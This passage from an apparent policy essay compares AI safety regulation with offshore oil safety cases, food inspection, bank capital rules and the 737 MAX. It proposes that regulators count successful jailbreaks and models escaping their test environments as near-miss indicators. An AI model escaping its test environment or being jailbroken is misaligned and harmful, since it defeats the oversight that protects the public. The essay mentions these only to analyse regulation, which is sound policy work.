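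The comparison with oil platforms is imperfect because AI companies revise their models and frameworks much more often than operators rebuild platforms. Fifteen companies could therefore submit more changes each year than one would expect from a group that size. The regulator would also be competing with those companies for the few people able to assess the changes.

Having few firms also weakens one argument for leaving the rules to industry. Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning is strongest when a regulator oversees thousands of different plants. With only a handful of developers using broadly similar methods, officials could study each one and write more specific rules, at least for matters that change slowly, such as protection against theft.

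### Fast-changing methods

A stronger argument for delegation is that AI changes quickly, so specific rules soon go out of date. American food regulators had a related problem. Inspectors took so long to review firms' plans that firms risked either being stuck with old plans or using new ones that nobody had checked.

Britain's offshore safety rules are a poor guide to how quickly AI rules need to take effect. More than seven years passed between the Piper Alpha disaster and the deadline by which every installation needed an accepted safety case. Barrell (1992), then running HSE's offshore division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that industry and governments often notice weaknesses in the rules only after a major accident. Platforms changed slowly enough that the lessons still applied when the new system was complete, but rules drawn from an AI accident might arrive several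 generations of models too late.

In one respect, rapid change may make planning more useful for AI than it was for chemicals. If the benefits faded in Bennear's study because firms ran out of cheap improvements, AI developers might take longer to run out, since each new generation of models brings new risks to study. But they would have to repeat the analysis properly each time instead of making superficial updates to an old framework.

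### Rare catastrophes

The rarity of catastrophes is a strong reason against leaving safety rules to industry. Meat inspectors could take samples every week and see whether a new plan had made a difference. But an AI developer with a dangerously weak safeguard might operate for years without a disaster, so a regulator could learn very little from its clean record.

Defenders of delegation can reply that offshore regulators faced the same difficulty and dealt with it by tracking smaller incidents. Since the early 1990s, HSE has collected reports of oil and gas leaks, which are far more common than explosions. AI regulators could similarly count successful jailbreaks and escapes by models from their test environments. These happen often enough for regulators to compare companies and see which safeguards fail.

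This is a promising idea, but it would need wider reporting duties than California's, which did not even cover the break-in at Hugging Face, an incident comparable to a very large gas leak. The counts would also be harder to interpret. Engineers understand fairly well how escaping gas causes an explosion, but nobody knows how many successful jailbreaks would happen before one led to a biological attack. A company that searched harder for jailbreaks would also report more of them, and could look less safe than a careless competitor.

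The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on the first serious accident to prompt corrections. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators could then ground the planes, but no regulator can recall an AI model's weights once thieves have copied them.

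### Strong competition

Competition gives AI developers a reason to understate risk, as it did for Boeing, which was trying to keep up with a new Airbus plane. A developer that decides its model is just below a threshold can release it sooner and with fewer safeguards. Developers also choose the thresholds, so they have more freedom than Boeing or the banks had. Boeing had to meet the FAA's airworthiness standards, and the banks had to put their estimates into a formula that regulators set.

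The banking comparison fits developers' claims about capabilities less well than their claims about safeguards. A bank gained nothing by telling its regulator that a borrower was risky, but an AI company can attract customers and investors by announcing that its model is unusually powerful. OpenAI (for GPT-5.3-Codex) and Anthropic (for its research threshold) both treated a threshold as reached without conclusive proof. Developers probably have more reason to exaggerate how well their safeguards work, because customers want powerful models and cannot easily test whether the safeguards are adequate.

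AI developers may also have less to lose from a disaster than an oil company does. An explosion kills the operator's own workers and destroys an expensive platform. The victims of an attack carried out with an AI model could almost all be strangers to the developer, and the damage could far exceed what the developer could pay. The developer would face lawsuits and lose customers only if investigators could trace the attack to its model.
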